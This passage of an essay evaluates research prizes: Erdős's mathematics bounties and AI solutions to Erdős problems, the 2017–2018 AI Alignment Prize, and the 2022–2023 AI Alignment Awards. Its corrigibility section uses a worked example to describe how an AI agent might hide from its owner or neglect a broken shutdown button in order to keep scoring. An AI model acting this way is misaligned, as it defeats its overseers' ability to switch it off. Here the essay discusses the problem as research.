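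The finding that rewards other than cash matter carries over best to alignment, since it does not depend on how judges score entries. Harwood and Gillen, for instance, did not work on natural latents for the $500. A prize from a trusted organisation might also help a newcomer get a job or a grant, much as a medal helped to sell a plough. But the agricultural society held its shows for a century, and farmers knew what its medals meant. A prize that runs once, or stops after a year, has little time to earn such trust.

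The experiments on dividing prize money also apply fairly well to alignment prizes in how entries are judged, but their tasks took a weekend or less. They suggest that an organiser who wants to meet many newcomers should offer several small prizes, and one who wants an unusual idea should offer a single large one. Novelty is a poor guide for an organiser who needs a correct theorem, though, because a wrong proof can be original.

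For precise conjectures, an organiser can now recreate much of what made the antibody contest work by stating the conjecture in Lean and accepting only Lean proofs. The solver then doesn't need to know anything about alignment. Language models have also changed what a small prize can buy. All these contests took place before they could help much with a proof. The formula gives the amount an entrant will spend, and $122 spent on running a model may now produce more mathematics than two hours of a person's time. Lorell's AI-assisted proof suggests that this can be enough for at least some of the field's conjectures. Models also make essays easier to write, but people still have to judge them.

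## Erdős's prizes for open mathematical problems

### How the offers worked

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, set the best-known precedent for a $500 bounty on a conjecture. For most of his life he had no home. He stayed with other mathematicians, lived on small lecture fees, and offered cash for solutions to hundreds of problems he had thought up. Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) traces the habit to the cafés of early twentieth-century Poland, where mathematicians offered a bottle of wine or a good meal to whoever solved a new problem.

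Erdős set the sums by guesswork. His friend and fellow mathematician Ronald Graham remembered him thinking about a problem for a while, getting nowhere, and deciding it might be a $25 problem or possibly a $100 one. Graham priced his own problems the same way, and according to *Ron Graham 1935 2020* (2020), a $1,000 problem on his scale was extremely hard. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, count only three Erdős problems with a prize above $1,000.

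Erdős often paid for a disproof as well as a proof, though not always the same amount. He offered $100 for a proof that a certain limit exists and $1,000 for a proof that it does not, and called the larger offer "really a joke" because he was certain the limit existed. For another problem he offered $500 for a proof and $100 for a counterexample.

It makes sense to pay for disproofs as well as proofs because conjectures are often false. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public database of Erdős problems. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 336 of them as proved and 139 as disproved in October 2026. An offer for proofs alone would have paid nothing for 29% of those results. The natural latents bounty offered only part of its $500 for a counterexample.

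Before he died, Erdős signed some blank cheques and left them with Graham, who also looked after a small fund for the prizes (Newswise, 1999). A nonprofit organisation in Iowa now handles claims. The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* lists three conditions for a prize: Erdős must have offered the sum in one of his own publications, a reputable peer-reviewed journal must have published the solution, and no similar journal may have published one earlier. Even then, the foundation may pay all, part or none of the prize. The foundation relies on journals to check solutions, whereas the funder of an alignment bounty has to check them or find someone who will.

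### Two prizes from question to cheque

In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that any set containing some fixed share of all the whole numbers, even one in a million, must contain evenly spaced runs of every length. For example, 5, 11, 17, 23 is an evenly spaced run of four. Klaus Roth proved the conjecture for runs of three in 1953. Endre Szemerédi proved it for runs of four in 1969, and later for every length.

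Erdős paid Szemerédi $1,000 in 1974, the first large sum he had to pay. According to Graham, Szemerédi took up the problem because he "could certainly use the money". Szemerédi later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, mainly for work that grew out of his solution to the problem.

The largest payment was for a problem about gaps between prime numbers. Near a large number *X*, the average gap between one prime and the next is about log *X* (the natural logarithm), but some gaps are much longer. In 1938 Robert Rankin proved that the longest gap below *X* is at least

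*c* × log *X* × (log log *X* × log log log log *X*)/(log log log *X*)²

for some fixed number *c*, once *X* is large enough. Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that this remains true however large a *c* one chooses. The fraction at the end grows extraordinarily slowly. It is about 1 when *X* has 100 digits, and it only reaches 2 when *X* has a million.

Improvements over the next 76 years raised *c* but did not show that it could be arbitrarily large. In 2014, James Maynard proved that it could, as did Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao, working independently of him. Erdős had died 18 years earlier. Graham, who recalled that the sum had seemed a bit "rash" even when Erdős first offered it, put $5,000 of his own money toward the prize. An equal split would have given each of the five $2,000.

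### Whether the money mattered

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Szemerédi apparently did want the $1,000. At a conference in Budapest in the summer of 1999, Ernie Croot heard Graham describe a $500 problem that Graham and Erdős had both worked on for years without success. Newswise reported that Croot was intrigued, started work when he got back to Georgia, and soon solved it. If he spent even 100 hours on it, he earned $5 an hour, slightly less than the American minimum wage at the time. A good lecture on the problem might have had the same effect without a prize.

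Some solvers valued the cheque as a souvenir. Erdős offered $100 to anyone who could show that the smallest network with a certain property had at most 10 billion points. *Erdos problem on Folkman graphs* records that Spencer won the money in 1988 by proving a bound below 3 billion. Erdős then offered another $100 for a bound below a million. Linyuan Lu lowered it to 9,697, received the cheque from Graham in December 2007, and put a picture of it on his website. In *The $25 problem*, the mathematician Woo Young Lee writes that the money was never the goal, because solving one of Erdős's problems was an honour in itself.

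The offers cost little. In 1998 Graham and his wife, the mathematician Fan Chung, published a collection of about 200 Erdős problems on graphs, which are networks of points and lines. By 2017 they had paid prizes for only three of them. Erdős could afford to offer prizes for hundreds of problems because most would stay unsolved for decades. Alignment researchers could do the same, but they usually offer money for one or two questions whose answers they need soon.

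The prize amounts also helped mathematicians decide what to work on. Bloom considers them a reasonable measure of how difficult or interesting Erdős thought a problem was, although Erdős sometimes quoted different sums for the same problem. This link between prize size and expected difficulty makes it hard to tell whether prizes speed up solutions. If problems with large prizes stay open longer, that may only be because Erdős was good at recognizing hard problems.

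### What AI systems have solved

Bloom started his database in 2023 and opened the problems to visitors' comments in August 2025. Amateurs and professionals soon began using language models to work through it. Willems shows that the share of problems with an answer rose from 35.5% to 47.2% between September 2025 and 17 October 2026. But the database gained slightly more problems than answers, so the number of unanswered problems rose from 640 to 645.

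AI systems produced some but not all of these answers, often with human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the contributions on a public list that Tao keeps. By the end of June 2026, the list held about 60 contributions by AI with no significant human help, at least 116 by people and AI working together, and about 80 searches for existing answers.

The most famous result is on the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, with the number of pairs growing slightly faster than *n*, because many of its points lie at the same distance from any given one. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a step of one across and eight up covers the same distance as a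 step of four across and seven up. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better: for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It replaced the grid's whole numbers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, which contain many more elements of size exactly 1, and projected the resulting patterns onto the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With this ε, the formula guarantees twice as many pairs as points only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. But the conjecture ruled out every fixed ε, so even one this small was enough to disprove it.

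Bloom writes in the same paper that the prize was $300 in 1982 and later $500, for a proof or a disproof. MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* mentions $500 only for a proof of the upper bound. The difference could matter because the foundation relies on what Erdős wrote. Nobody has reported a payment. A $500 prize is very unlikely to have influenced OpenAI.

Prize money may matter more to people who pay to run a model themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems, and each model could spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other models solved none. At that success rate, someone spending $300 on each attempt would need prizes of about $10,000 to break even. To break even on a $500 prize, they would need a 60% chance of success.

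Easier problems are cheaper, and the models are improving quickly. In May a Google DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). If each attempt cost $300, each solution cost about $11,800, including failures. In October OpenAI released a much larger set of results in many areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 full or partial solutions from about 4,000 problems, and very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 each. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 hard problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

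Finding a solution also brings less honour when AI can produce one easily. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he said. Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics outside his job in customer service support, still enjoys working on the problems and often simplifies the proofs that language models give him. Small prizes that rely on prestige may now attract fewer people like Alon.

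### Old answers and loose wording

The rush of AI solutions showed that some "open" problems had already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve Problem 333. They believed it was the first Erdős problem a model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price solved Problem 728 in January, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

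One of these old answers was to a problem with a $1,000 prize. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. In {1, 2, 4}, for instance, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. On a seven-hour clock, counting backwards past zero also gives 4, 5 and 6. Each difference from 1 to 6 then appears exactly once, so {1, 2, 4} is a "perfect difference set" for that clock. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set is part of a perfect difference set for a clock of some size. He repeated the conjecture in at least 16 papers published between 1976 and 1997.

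Alexeev and Mixon showed that the conjecture fails for {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While writing up their result, they discovered by accident that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, 29 years before Erdős first asked the question. Hall's paper appeared in a famous journal, and a standard book of unsolved problems cites it two sentences before presenting the conjecture as open. Language models could not find Hall's result even when heavily prompted that it existed. Alexeev and Mixon wondered whether Hall had made a mistake that everyone else knew about, so they had ChatGPT write a proof in Lean, which confirmed both counterexamples. The foundation's rule about earlier publications seems to exclude Alexeev and Mixon from the $1,000 prize.

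Erdős also worded this conjecture differently in different papers, so whether the shorter set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies for the $1,000 depends on the paper. A perfect difference set needs a clock with *q*² + *q* + 1 hours for some whole number *q*, and he sometimes required *q* to be prime. {1, 2, 4, 8} refutes the version that requires a prime. It does not refute the general version, because it is part of a perfect difference set on a clock with 73 hours, where *q* is 8.

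A loosely stated problem sometimes has a trivial answer. Another of Erdős's problems involves arranging a given number of points so that no two are closer than one unit and the greatest distance between any two is as small as possible. Erdős conjectured that three of the points must form an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit, and offered $100 for a counterexample and $50 for a proof. With four points, the best arrangement is a square, which contains no such triangle and would win the $100 if the conjecture were read literally. Erdős clearly meant large numbers of points, and a human solver would see that, but a model that searches for any valid proof or disproof may find the loophole first.

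Bloom rewrites unclear statements and asks readers to tell him if he has changed the content by mistake. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how two mathematicians used a model to look for forgotten answers and corrected a misprint in Problem 1041. The database still listed 11 ambiguous statements in October 2026.

Computer checking does not solve this, because a Lean proof can be correct and still prove a different statement from the original problem. For the 68 hard problems, Epoch AI took most of the Lean statements from an existing library and had software write the rest, each of which Bloom compared with the original problem. When Leech and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's October release four days after it came out, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI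 had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

This leaves people with a lot to check. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages for which AI produced the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human has read or will read. Anyone who offers a cash prize for a proof can expect to receive some of these.

### How alignment bounties compare

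Erdős could rely on other people to check solutions because many experts cared about the answers regardless of the prizes. In November 2025 van Doorn posted a partial answer to Problem 1102. Terence Tao questioned it the same day without being paid to, and van Doorn persuaded him that the argument worked. Nine mathematicians, including some of the best in the world, explained and commented on the unit distance proof. Alignment theory has far fewer such readers, and it was lucky that two as careful as Harwood and Gillen examined the flawed natural latents proof.

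Mathematicians also agree on what counts as a solution. They may find a theorem dull and still accept its proof, so the foundation can defer to a journal's decision even if the referees don't share Erdős's tastes. In contrast, two sensible judges of essays about the shutdown problem can disagree about whether an idea is progress at all. Alignment bounties for precise conjectures do meet the mathematical standard, as Lorell's machine-checked proof showed, but there is no agreement outside a small group that the conjectures are worth proving.

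Erdős's reputation helped with that. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, and people who worked on his problems could see that earlier ones had led to important mathematics. Still, many of his problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known methods, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*. He also spent two decades promoting a conjecture that Hall had already refuted. But he posed so many problems that a few dozen poor ones did little harm to his reputation. People who offer alignment bounties have posed only a handful, and hardly anyone has solved them, so an outsider can't yet tell whose problems tend to lead to important research.

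A solution to an Erdős problem can be valuable even if it has no practical use. A pattern of so many points that their number has 10³⁶ digits is of no practical use, but soon after the unit distance proof came out, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Proofs in alignment theory can also contain reusable mathematics, but the people paying for them mostly want to make AI systems safer. Even an elegant proof about shutdown is of little use to them if it relies on a poor definition of shutdown.

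This difference also affects how long a sponsor can wait. Erdős lost nothing while the prime gaps problem stayed open, and $10,000 was still available to the solvers long after his death. Wentworth and Lorell needed their answer before they could rebuild their theory on it.

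## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018: paying for the best recent work

The AI Alignment Prize had no set question, unlike Erdős's prizes, which were each for a particular problem. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev invited people to publish new work on alignment, waited a few months, and paid for the work they thought was best.

### The rules

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000, funded by Paul Christiano, for work first published between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Entries had to contain new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than humans. They could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, but the dangers of existing machine learning systems were off topic. One to five winners would share the money, with at least $2,500 for first place. The organisers said they would judge subjectively and Christiano would have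 the final say.

People entered by posting a link under the announcement or sending an email. Teams could enter, and nobody could win twice in the same round. When a professional alignment researcher asked whether to leave the prize to others, the organisers said they didn't want to exclude experts. They would also accept a paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought.

One reader noticed that the deadline gave people a reason to hold back their ideas, because late entrants could learn from early ones. The reader suggested that Christiano promise extra credit to early entries that others built on. The organisers didn't reply, but they did offer feedback on early entries, which gave people some reason not to wait.

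The first round drew very mixed entries. One compared alignment to parenting. Another was a mathematical draft extending an earlier paper on corrigibility. A third proposed raising AI systems in a virtual world and releasing only the best-behaved into the real one. One entrant also hoped to interest people in their art.

Slepnev sent much the same feedback to many entrants, and published it as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). He compared alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. The builders understand the materials on their own side, such as mathematics and computer science. The far side has empathy, respect and human values, which would be very useful, but nobody knows how they work. Too many entrants had designed bridges out of materials from the far bank. In the discussion, Slepnev wondered whether to tell contestants to aim for a very small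 advance in understanding, because trying to solve all of alignment at once seemed to make their work unproductive.

### Four rounds and 17 awards

| Round | Period | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| 2 | January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
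| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The entry counts are not quite comparable across rounds, because the organisers counted participants for the third round and allowed each participant only one entry in the fourth.

| Round | Winner | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | $5,000 | *Goodhart Taxonomy*, on the ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can fail |
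| 1 | Tobias Baumann | $2,000 | A proposal to give an AI system an unimportant extra goal, so that blackmailers threaten that instead of something valuable |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | Performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other |
| 1 | John Maxwell | $2,000 | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*, a design for a safe AI system |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | $2,000 | Posts on being legible to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents |
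| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | $2,000 | A post and a paper on which theories of rational choice common AI designs would end up following |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | $5,000 | A 67-page paper on possible sources of misalignment in agents that learn from rewards |
| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | $4,000 | Short posts, including *Robustness to Scale*, on whether a safety method still works when an AI system becomes more capable |
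| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | $3,000 | Posts on the ways human values are under-defined, with suggested workarounds |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | $2,000 | A mathematical treatment of agents that avoid extreme optimisation |
| 2 | Alex Zhu | $1,000 | Posts framing several alignment problems |
| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | $7,500 | *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | $2,500 | Two posts on how to stop an agent causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room |
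| 4 | Alexander Turner | $7,500 | A way to penalise an agent for actions that change its ability to achieve other goals |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | $7,500 | *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about |
| 4 | Ryan Carey | $2,500 | A response to three problems with one approach to corrigibility |
| 4 | Wei Dai | $2,500 | Two posts, partly on how AI systems might corrupt human values by accident or on purpose |

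Mowshowitz and colleagues weren't fans of Maxwell's overall proposal but rewarded the entry because the philosophical ideas around it intrigued them. Garrabrant submitted four posts in the second round and noticed that readers had voted them into exactly the reverse of his own order. He asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four as his entry.

Of the 14 winners, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000. In the first two rounds, the organisers listed Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu as unaffiliated with any institution. Their awards came to $5,000 out of $30,000.

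### Whether the prize caused the work

The best evidence that the prize produced new work comes from two of its largest awards. When a reader asked whether the winning pieces would have appeared anyway, Garrabrant replied that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and that he probably would not have finished it. He said that finishing it also got him writing in public and led to the posts he had written since. The idea was older than the prize entry, and when he submitted the post he pointed the judges to an earlier version, which had one fewer category, fewer examples and nothing about how to reduce the problem, in case they wanted to pay only for what was new.

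After the prize closed, Kosoy said that the essay on the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come out much later. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that an essay would suit this prize. In hindsight, Kosoy thought writing the essay had been the right decision regardless of the prize. Four years later, the agenda had its own $50,000 prize.

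These two works won $12,500, about a fifth of all the prize money. Both authors were speaking in public to people who had just paid them, so they had some reason to be generous in crediting the prize. But their accounts are specific, and it is plausible that a deadline would get someone to finish a half-written draft. Neither author said they had needed the money.

Some people who won nothing also credited the prize with motivating them. One reader said it had spurred them to put real effort into alignment. They didn't fully understand why, but were confident that the reason wasn't financial. They guessed that the prize showed that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. An entrant in the first round had been thinking about an idea for several months and wrote it up because of the competition. Everitt, who won in the second round, thought the recognition mattered more than the money.

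Everitt and Hutter's award is the clearest case of the prize rewarding work it didn't prompt, because their paper was already under way. Some people who knew about the prize also did no extra work for it. One reader considered writing more to compete for the money but didn't, and another had not realised that blog posts counted.

### Whether the winners already had support

After the fourth round, a commenter who worked on LessWrong looked through the list of winners. As far as they could see, each winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention for the prize. The commenter had not entered because they had a job and expected a winning entry to take about a month.

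Turner replied with a counterexample. During the third round, Turner was researching the computational design of molecules and finishing coursework, and had worked on the winning ideas in spare time. The first post, about an agent that may make only approved kinds of changes to the world, took perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, plus a lot of thinking on walks and in dull classes. The second post began with a comment from Demski about the worst flaw in the first. Turner solved it in about five hours on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland, then spent three hours formalising the solution and five making it look nice.

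If "a few months" means three, the two posts took 78 to 143 hours, so the $2,500 came to $17 to $32 an hour. That is much better than most small prizes pay, but Turner had other reasons to do the work. The first post started as part of an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley, and Turner extended it for a statistics course. By the fourth round, CHAI (2019) could announce that a former intern had won.

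So the commenter's claim was only slightly too strong, because Turner was a graduate student applying to join the field, not an outsider with an unrelated job.

### Why entries fell

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in January 2019, saying that participation had been slowing from round to round. But nearly all of the decline came between the second and third rounds, when entries fell from 37 to 12. The first round had about 40 entries and the fourth had ten.

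Slepnev thought the first two rounds had benefited from novelty. If so, the biggest fall should have come after the first round, but publicity may have delayed it. In March 2018, when entries for the second round were running behind the first, Mowshowitz published a reminder more than two weeks before the deadline. LessWrong lists no reminder for the third or fourth round. A reader of the original announcement had worried that the prize would "quietly fade out of consciousness", and at least one person said they had forgotten about it until they read that it was over.

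One entrant suggested that about 30 people had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce. This entrant had felt the same way in the second round. Others said they had been put off by having to compete with professionals who already had funding. The timing fits, because people deciding whether to enter the third round had just seen first prize go to a 67-page paper by two established researchers. But most of the people who stopped entering didn't say why, and nobody surveyed them.

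The prizes did not shrink, so too little money is a poor explanation for the fall, as one reader pointed out. The promised minimum was $10,000 in each of the last three rounds, and the amount paid per entry rose more than fivefold between the first round and the last. Too little money better explains why so few people made alignment prizes a serious part of their plans. Three months before the prize began, Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, planned to spend about $120,000 that year on independent researchers, at $10,000 for a month of full-time work. At that rate, all four rounds together paid for six months of one person's time. The month of work that the LessWrong employee thought necessary would have cost as much as the whole minimum prize pool, and the employee had no guarantee of winning any of it.

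One reader thought prizes might start to work if a productive researcher could live on them. Garrabrant, the most successful entrant, earned $12,750 in 14 months if he and Demski split their award equally. Slepnev agreed that ten times the money might bring growth, but he expected the extra money to attract mostly bad entries. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but he had no way to create more of it.

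The organisers also didn't promise that the prize would continue, and they announced each new round only when the last one had ended. One person who had failed to finish an entry in time for the fourth round was looking forward to the fifth, and suggested a prize every two years. That might have suited both this person and a doctoral student who had hoped the prize would provide some motivation to write up results later in the degree. The uncertainty about future rounds can explain why slow, careful work was missing, but it can't easily explain the loss of 25 entries in three months, since many of the early entries were short posts that didn't need much planning.

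### The decision to stop

A reader argued that low entry numbers would correct themselves, because each entrant would have a better chance of winning, which should attract others. Slepnev expected fewer entries to make the prize less prestigious, so that even fewer people would enter. The last two rounds give his view some support. The organisers thought two and a half months might have been too short, so Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave people more than twice as long in the fourth round, but they still received fewer entries. However, two rounds are very little evidence, and the limit of one entry per person may have lowered the count.

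The quality of the entries had not obviously fallen. In the last round, the organisers awarded twice the promised minimum and gave prizes to four of the ten entries. Another reader thought the last two rounds were a reasonable steady state for a prize of this size, and that the first two had raised expectations too high. Someone suggested accepting nominations, so that authors wouldn't have to submit their own work. This would have suited a prize for the best recent work, since the judges could then have considered everything published in the period.

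Slepnev took responsibility for proposing the closure and said the others had agreed. His main reason was that working on a project without growth was not fun, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for changing the prize so that it would grow. A contest with ten entries and four deserving winners was a fairly cheap way to reward good work, but it needed someone who wanted to run it.

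Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons from the prize and asked people to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month. One reader sent the first reminder 12 hours early and remarked on how little the three people behind the prize had engaged with questions about it. Other reminders followed. Someone later searched his posts for the write-up, couldn't find it, and asked whether he had published it. Nobody answered, and the write-up seems never to have appeared.

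## The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–2023: essay contests on two problems

The AI Alignment Prize had accepted any new work on alignment, and most of its money went to people already doing such work. Nearly four years after that prize closed, the organisers of AI Alignment Awards set two specific problems and sought newcomers.

### Choosing the questions

The organisers began with a small bounty for contest questions. In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, one of them, Akash Wasil, offered $20 for a link to a helpful existing question and $500 for a good new one. Ideally, a bright school pupil who knew nothing about machine learning could understand the question and answer it in a few hours. It had to be possible to give a good answer without solving alignment altogether, and the answers had to show whether the entrant had noticed the hard parts or assumed them away.

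Wasil's team liked the "strawberry problem" of how to get an AI system to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. But they worried that contestants would get distracted by the molecular biology. In the end they took both contest questions from existing research papers.

### The two problems

The first contest asked how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had produced it in a simple video game, CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

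Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But Langosco and colleagues knew which two goals they had to separate. Someone training an agent on a complicated task may not know which unintended goals it could learn, and so may not be able to design examples that separate them from the intended one.

The second contest asked how to ensure that powerful AI systems are open to being shut down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had studied an agent that follows one set of goals if nobody presses its off button and another if somebody does. They proved that the agent may try to prevent the button from being pressed or try to get it pressed, depending on how much it values being switched off.

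Suppose the cleaner scores 100 points if left running and *c* points if switched off, and its owner has a 20% chance of pressing the button. The cleaner's expected score is then 80 + 0.2*c*. If hiding from its owner loses it five points of cleaning but prevents the press, its expected score from hiding is 95, so it hides whenever *c* is below 75. If knocking over a plant pot also loses it five points of cleaning but raises the chance of a press to 90%, its expected score from doing so is 9.5 + 0.9*c*, so it knocks over the pot whenever *c* is above about 101.

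With *c* set to 100, the cleaner does neither, because it scores the same whether or not its owner presses the button. But it also has no reason to maintain the button. If the button breaks, the cleaner is certain to score 100 points, and a repair that took one point's worth of cleaning time would lower its expected score to 99.2. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair such safety measures, or at least report the fault, and to build other agents only if those agents would also obey shutdown commands. They knew of no design that met all their requirements.

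### Rules and scoring

AI Alignment Awards announced the contests in November 2022 and later moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023. Entrants sent a summary of up to 500 words and could attach longer material. The organisers said they would often ask entrants with promising summaries for more, so that people could get feedback before spending a lot of time on proofs or experiments. Professional alignment researchers could enter, and so could people with a paper on its way to a journal or conference.

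The rules originally posted gave 25% of the marks for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed such a problem or otherwise advanced the science of alignment, and 25% for explaining the proposal's limitations. About ten students would mark the entries without seeing the entrants' names. Entries that scored at least 85 out of 100 would go to about five senior judges and earn at least $1,000 each, until these payments reached $500,000. The senior judges would then choose at least three entries on each problem for final prizes of $5,000 or more.

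Under this scheme, an entrant could earn half the marks by understanding the problem and being honest about the weaknesses of their answer. They needed at least 35 of the other 50 to reach the senior judges. Those marks rewarded a clear explanation of how the proposal would help, and none were given separately for whether it would work.

A reader called Lawrence noticed that these rules did not match the website. They allowed 1,000 words instead of 500, didn't mention attachments, and gave a deadline of 1 December. They also described two rounds of judging, whereas the website named four judges who would read entries as they came in. The organisers had posted an old version by accident, and they replaced it. Another reader then found that the new rules allowed one entry per problem while the website allowed several. The organisers said there was no limit.

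The actual judging differed somewhat from both descriptions. The organisers thanked four first-round judges, including Lauro Langosco, whom the website had listed on the main panel. The final judges were Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth.

### Entries and payments

The contests drew 118 entries, more than the roughly 100 that the AI Alignment Prize received over four rounds. AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes on 13 July 2023.

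| Problem | Winner | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical framework for how goals form in training |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | A way to train an agent together with a checkable explanation of its behaviour |
| Goal misgeneralization | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | An argument that AI systems could predict human values from other human values |
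| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems and a proposed solution |
| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | An impossibility proof |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | A proposal to make shutdown useful to the agent |
| Shutdown | Ethan Perez and three colleagues | $6,000 | Tests of language models, written by language models |

The organisers also counted five honourable mentions of $1,000 but listed six people, one of them anonymous. One recipient, Jan Betley, called the award a "first round prize" in *Self-shutdown AI*, which suggests that the honourable mentions went to entries that reached the senior judges but won no final prize. If so, only 12 or 13 of the 118 entries reached those judges.

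Including six honourable mentions, the contests paid out $67,000, of which $43,000 was for the shutdown problem. Open Philanthropy lists a $75,000 grant for a contest on that problem alone, which would have left $32,000 for running costs. If the grant paid for both contests, it left $8,000. The listed amount is less than one prize at the advertised $100,000, but Open Philanthropy updated it in January 2024, six months after the results, so the original amount may have been different.

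### The entries on goal misgeneralization

Ruthenis argued that training tends to give a system a goal "upstream" of the intended one, meaning something that usually leads to it. In CoinRun, moving right led to the coin. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, and they came to love their children. Ruthenis added that what a system learns to value next depends on what it already values, so someone predicting its final goals would have to work through its training step by step.

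The entry included mathematics for upstream goals and a sketch of how to describe the step-by-step process. Ruthenis hoped that an improved version could tell developers how to set up training to produce the values they wanted. But the process might be too sensitive to chance to predict. Even a perfect theory would cover only something like the system's basic urges, which the system might revise after thinking about ethics. Wentworth had doubts about the proposal but praised its "unusually strong grasp" of upstream goals.

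De Sousa proposed summarising an agent's workings in stages, starting from the full calculation that leads from the agent's situation to how well it does. Each stage would replace small pieces of the calculation with simpler ones. The pieces would be small enough to test exhaustively against their replacements, and the final version would be small enough to analyse completely. Developers would train the agent and its explanation together.

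The agent might then behave well in a completely new situation, as long as each small piece received only familiar kinds of input. De Sousa admitted that ordinary training might not find such explanations, and that the method would work only for certain agents and environments. Ngo found the entry rough, but thought some of its ideas could be promising with more work.

De Font-Reaulx started from the fact that people can't tell an AI system what they think of every possible outcome, so it has to predict most of their preferences. People predict each other's values all the time, though many researchers think human values are too complicated for an AI system to predict. In a later paper on the same argument, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of being confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom,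 despite never having met the cousin.

Such predictions are possible because people want many things only for the sake of other things. De Font-Reaulx calculates an outcome's value to a person by adding its value in itself to the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose someone would count catching flu as a loss of 100 points, and believes that a vaccine would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points to that person, even if they have never thought about it. It is worth nothing to someone who believes they are immune.

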